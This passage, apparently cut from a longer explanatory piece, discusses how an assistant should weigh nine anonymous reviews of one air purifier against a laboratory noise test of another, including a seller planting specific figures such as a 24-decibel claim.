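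If all nine are genuine and wrote independently, giving them so little weight throws away good evidence that A works well. But the assistant can't tell whether they did, and even strong evidence that A is a good purifier wouldn't show that it is quieter than B.

This kind of answer wouldn't stop a seller who plants specific details instead of general praise. If a comment said that A measured 24 decibels beside someone's bed, the assistant would count it as a specific report and have no test of A to check it against. It should then describe the figure as one anonymous person's measurement and not present it as equally reliable to B's laboratory result.
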